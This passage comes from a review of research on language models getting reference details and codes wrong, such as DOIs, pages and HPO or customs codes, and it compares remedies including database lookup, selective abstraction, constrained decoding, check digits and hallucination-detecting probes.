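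They got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. If the errors had been spread evenly, about 23% of the references would have been fully correct, so the errors cluster in the same references. The table gives the percentage of correct fields for all papers, for highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, and for papers from 2025 and 2026.

| Field | All papers | Highly cited | Recent |
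|---|---|---|---|
| Type of publication | 91.1% | 99.4% | 72.4% |
| Author (first surname only) | 91.1% | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Year | 88.3% | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | 87.6% | 97.4% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 83.3% | 89.8% | 57.2% |
| Title | 80.6% | 90.6% | 71.6% |
| Pages | 77.5% | 93.2% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 75.5% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Issue number | 72.0% | 74.1% | 59.3% |
| All fields | 83.6% | 92.7% | 65.0% |

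Rao and Callison-Burch describe their results as broadly consistent with earlier studies, in which titles were the most accurate field and DOIs the least. But in their own data, titles ranked sixth of nine fields for accuracy and issue numbers ranked last. The prompt already contained the title and first author, so accuracy on those two fields reveals little about recall. Most of the title errors are small differences in wording or formatting.

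Most of the remaining errors were omissions. Of all the fields, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were invented and 1.0% belonged to another paper. Of the DOIs, 16.0% were missing and about 8.5% were present but wrong, including some that belonged to a preprint of the right paper. In the test by Linardon and colleagues, GPT-4o got 38% of its DOIs wrong, but it had to come up with the papers itself.

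Rao and Callison-Burch think errors remain even when the answer is online because the models often find the right paper but then write its details from memory instead of copying them. In one reference to a well-known 2012 paper, Gemini 3 Flash got everything right except the pages, which it gave as 539–547 instead of 548–556. The range has the right length but starts nine pages too early, which looks more like faulty recall than faulty copying. The models searched for 97.4% of the references, yet accuracy was 27.7 points lower for recent papers than for highly cited ones, as one would expect if they still relied on memory.

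That drop may also have occurred because search engines had not indexed the newest papers well. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 to 34.6% for 2026, and memory can't explain that difference because the model's knowledge ends in October 2024. The overall drop also ranged from 9.7 points for Gemini to 38.7 for Claude, so the quality of the search may matter a great deal. The researchers could not determine the cause because the companies do not reveal which details a model copied from a web page.

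In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) separated finding a paper from writing down its details. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 computer-science papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". In one condition the model had only web search. In the other two it searched DBLP, a database of computer-science publications, then wrote the reference itself in one and told software which record to export in the other. The table shows averages over three runs.

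| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes | DBLP, software exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Details or authors missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

When the model had only web search, it sometimes replaced unfamiliar details with more familiar ones, such as changing the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal Abu Hammad". When it had the DBLP record, it got no details wrong but often left out the DOI, volume or pages. This fits the SNOMED CT results, in which models copied codes from a list almost without error. False details therefore seem to come mainly from recall, while omissions can also happen when the model has the details but doesn't include them in its output.

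The 82.7% needs a caveat because Szeider took the correct answers from DBLP too, so any exported record for the right paper counted as fully correct. The remaining errors were all in identifying the paper described, and some descriptions fit more than one.

Rao and Callison-Burch tried a remedy in which the model still writes the final reference. Their tool, clibib, fetches a paper's record through Zotero, a program for managing references, and no language model touches the record on the way. They used it in two ways:

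1. *During the search.* The model searched the web, called clibib and wrote the reference in one process. For GPT-5 and Claude, the share of correct fields rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but 4.8% of the fields that had been right became wrong. (Google's software did not allow this combination for Gemini.)
2. *In a separate revision.* The model first wrote a reference with web search alone. Software then fetched the record, and the model corrected its reference against it. For all three models together, correct fields rose from 83.6% to 91.5% and fully correct references from 50.9% to 78.3%. Only 0.8% of the correct fields became wrong.

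The researchers credit the separation of searching from revising, but the two versions also differ in how they found the paper. In the separate revision, the software looked up each record by the web address, DOI or title stored in the benchmark, whereas in the first version the model had to find the paper itself. The 78.3% therefore measures how well models correct a reference when someone has already identified the paper, and a user who has only a title may get worse results.

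Zotero also supplied many of the answers that the researchers treated as correct, which could inflate the gain. But the gain was larger in the three fields of research where they had compared those answers with another database (9.8 points) than overall (8.0 points). If the gain came from mistakes shared by Zotero's output and the reference answers, we would expect it to be smaller in those fields.

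Models did not always use the record, even when it was in the prompt. Claude filled in only 32% of its missing fields during the separate revision, compared with 43% when it called the tool itself. Neither method helped much when the model had started from the wrong paper.

### Making the answer less specific

A model without a lookup tool can still avoid false details by giving fewer of them. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose a method called *selective abstraction*, which has four stages:

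1. The model writes its answer.
2. It splits the answer into single claims, such as "Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897".
3. It states how confident it is in each claim. For each one below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions, such as "July 1897" and "1897", and rates those too. The software keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none.
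4. The model combines the selected claims into a new text.

To measure how much information this loses, the researchers count how many things of the same type fit a claim:

I(c) = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of that type)

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. Claims that fit fewer people score higher, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. A claim that fits everyone scores zero. Dividing the total score after the change by the total before it gives the share of information that remains.

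Raising the threshold removes more errors but more information too. Goren and colleagues plotted the share of unsupported claims against the share of information kept, and compared the areas under the curves, where smaller is better. They tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. Compared with deleting uncertain claims, selective abstraction reduced the area by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for the other questions. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies.

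They also adapted DRAG, the method by Yona and colleagues that keeps what several sampled answers have in common. When both methods kept the same amount of information, the share of unsupported claims was lower with selective abstraction, by 16 percentage points for biographies and 26 for the other questions. DRAG was designed for short answers, so this comparison may be unfair to it.

These gains support the idea that models often answer in more detail than their knowledge allows. As with DRAG, some of the vaguer claims may be lucky guesses. An easy guess such as "born in England" earns a lower information score than a specific claim, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

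Giving a less precise answer works well for dates, because a month or year is still true and useful. Doses can also be given less precisely. If a model cannot recall whether a digoxin tablet contains 125 or 250 micrograms, it can say "less than a milligram", which is true of both and rules out 1.25 milligrams. That answer isn't precise enough to prescribe from, but it would help a reader notice a misplaced decimal point.

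With ataxia's code, the measure itself breaks down. At most ten of the 18,988 HPO codes start with HP:000125, so a claim that gives only this beginning scores at least

1 − log(10) / log(18,988) = 0.77

This scores about twice as high as "born in London", but the reader can't look anything up with it. The formula counts how many alternatives a claim excludes, and the codes that remain share no meaning. The same is true of a DOI without its last digits. As with DRAG, the only useful step is to leave out the code.

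Selective abstraction also depends on the model's stated confidence. If the model states high confidence in a false code, the software keeps it. Goren and colleagues do not report results for identifiers, so it is unknown how often this would happen.

### Allowing only valid codes

*Constrained decoding* prevents a model from writing a code that does not exist. Before each token, software works out which tokens could still lead to a code on an official list, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest:

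P′(token) = P(token) / total probability of the allowed tokens

The software usually stores the list as a *trie*, a tree in which codes with the same beginning share a branch. In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) build the tree from single characters and work out in advance which tokens fit at each point. Their version handles lists of about 100,000 entries. It also allows tokens of any length, so it works whether a model writes digits one at a time or in groups.

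Suppose a model is writing the code for ataxia and has reached HP:000125. Only 0, 1 and 7 would complete a real code. The model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, and spreads the other 0.20 over the remaining digits. Constrained decoding rules out those digits, which raises the three probabilities to 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125. Under greedy decoding, the model still writes 0, which completes the code for seizure.

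Removing invalid options can correct an answer only if the model's first choice is invalid and its best valid choice is right. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that this generally improves answers if the model's earlier reasoning stays the same. The benefit is probably small for HPO codes, because the list of valid codes would block only about a third of random endings after 000.

Checking one token at a time can also distort the choice of code. Suppose a model gives 000 a probability of 0.4 as the first token and would then always complete ataxia's code. It gives 001 a probability of 0.6, but five-sixths of that goes to codes that do not exist. Ataxia's code therefore has 0.4 of the 0.5 probability on valid codes, or 80%. But the software allows 001 because some real codes start with it, so under sampling the model still chooses that token 60% of the time and produces ataxia's code only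 40% of the time. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this bias as a general problem with the method.

*AdapTrack* (2025) gives an example from programming. A model was about to write "matrix_rank", a name that was no longer valid, instead of "linalg.matrix_rank". The software blocked the invalid name only after the model had written "matrix_". The model had to continue from there, and the most likely result was "matrix_power", a different operation to which it had assigned a very low probability.

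In *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 11 small models to assign descriptions of shipped goods to one of 5,612 six-digit customs codes. Restricting the models to valid codes lowered their average accuracy from 14.0% to 11.3%. Gemma 2 9B improved from 21.8% to 31.3%, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 11.3% to 1.5%. Llama normally writes several digits as one token, and the researchers' software allowed only single-digit tokens. A trie like Xu and Bouyarmane's would avoid this failure, but they too note that accuracy on very long lists depends on the model rather than the decoder.

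Accuracy rose to 62.7% after Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the models with the restriction in place. They did not fine-tune the models to write codes without the restriction, so the training may account for most of the gain. Customs codes are also easier to learn than HPO codes, because their first digits represent broad categories of goods. Accuracy here means agreement with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced the reference codes.

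A simpler test, which needs no list of valid codes, is to have software recalculate a code's check digit from its other digits. This would have caught nearly all the nonexistent SNOMED CT codes in the study by Born and colleagues. But it cannot detect a real code that belongs to something else, and real codes that did not match the reference answer were more common in that study than nonexistent ones.

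Using the check digit to repair a code is riskier than using it to reject one. Under the ISBN rule, 1258 is valid. If a model writes 1358 by mistake, software that changes only the last digit produces 1355, which passes the test but is still wrong. The repair has removed the only sign of the error. Constrained decoding carries a similar risk, because every code it produces looks legitimate.

### Detecting invented details as the model writes them

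A probe on the model's activations could catch errors that no check on the format can. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained such probes on long answers full of names, dates, numbers and citations. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or not. For every token, the probe calculates

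p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at that token and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The score for a whole detail is the highest score of any of its tokens. This suits identifiers, because one wrong token is enough to make them false. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may lie only in "02".

For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.87. Semantic entropy, a method that samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. Training a small set of additional weights inside the model along with the probe raised the AUC to 0.90. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of the true details, this version caught 72% of the false ones. In an answer with 15 true details and five false ones, it would flag about four of the false ones and one or two of the true ones.

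The labels are imperfect too. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. Claude also missed about a fifth of the false details that the researchers planted in accurate text.

Obeso and colleagues found that, for Llama 3.1 8B, the probes detected false names, dates and numbers about equally well. This is evidence against the idea that models have a much weaker internal signal of error for numbers than for names. However, these categories come from standard language software and do not separate DOIs or medical codes from other text.

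It is less clear what the probes detect. A probe on one model also recognized false details written by another, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text. The model with the probe had only read those details, not tried to recall them, so the signal cannot simply be a trace of failed recall. It may partly reflect how familiar or plausible a detail is to the model reading it. If so, a probe might miss the error when the code for seizure is given as the code for ataxia, because it is a real code in the right format. The researchers say the main limitation of their approach is this kind of error, a false relation between real things.

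They also had the software stop an answer and abstain whenever a token's score exceeded 0.5. On SimpleQA, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the questions it answered from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 55% to 9% and correct ones from 21% to 10%. The model's activations therefore contain information that could prevent most of its false answers, but using it this way also removes more than half of the correct ones.

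*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear formula with a small neural network, which can pick up more complex patterns, and reports better detection.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Measured effect | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the codes | Too little exposure | Llama 2 exceeded 99% accuracy on HPO codes | Failures when the question uses different wording |
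| Web search | Details missing from the weights | 83.6% of fields and 50.9% of references fully right (no comparison without search) | Omitted fields, details of recent papers |
| Revision against a database record | Faulty recall after finding the paper | Fully correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3% | Ignored or missing records, wrong papers |
| Direct export from a database | Omissions when the model writes the reference | Fully correct references rose from 47.1% to 82.7% | Wrong papers |
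| Selective abstraction | More detail than the model's knowledge supports | Area under the error curve 13% to 21% smaller than with deletion | Confident errors, codes with no useful coarse form |
| Constrained decoding | Invented or malformed codes | No invalid codes, but customs-code accuracy fell from 14.0% to 11.3% without fine-tuning | Valid codes for the wrong thing |
| Check-digit test | Miswritten or invented digits | Verhoeff's method catches every single-digit error and about 90% of random numbers | Valid codes for the wrong thing |
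| Probe that triggers abstention | Answering without reliable knowledge | Wrong answers fell from 55% to 9% of questions | Undetected errors, and the loss of over half the correct answers |
| Switching off selected neurons | Network components linked to errors | DOI accuracy changed from 54.6% to 55.2% | Nearly all false DOIs |
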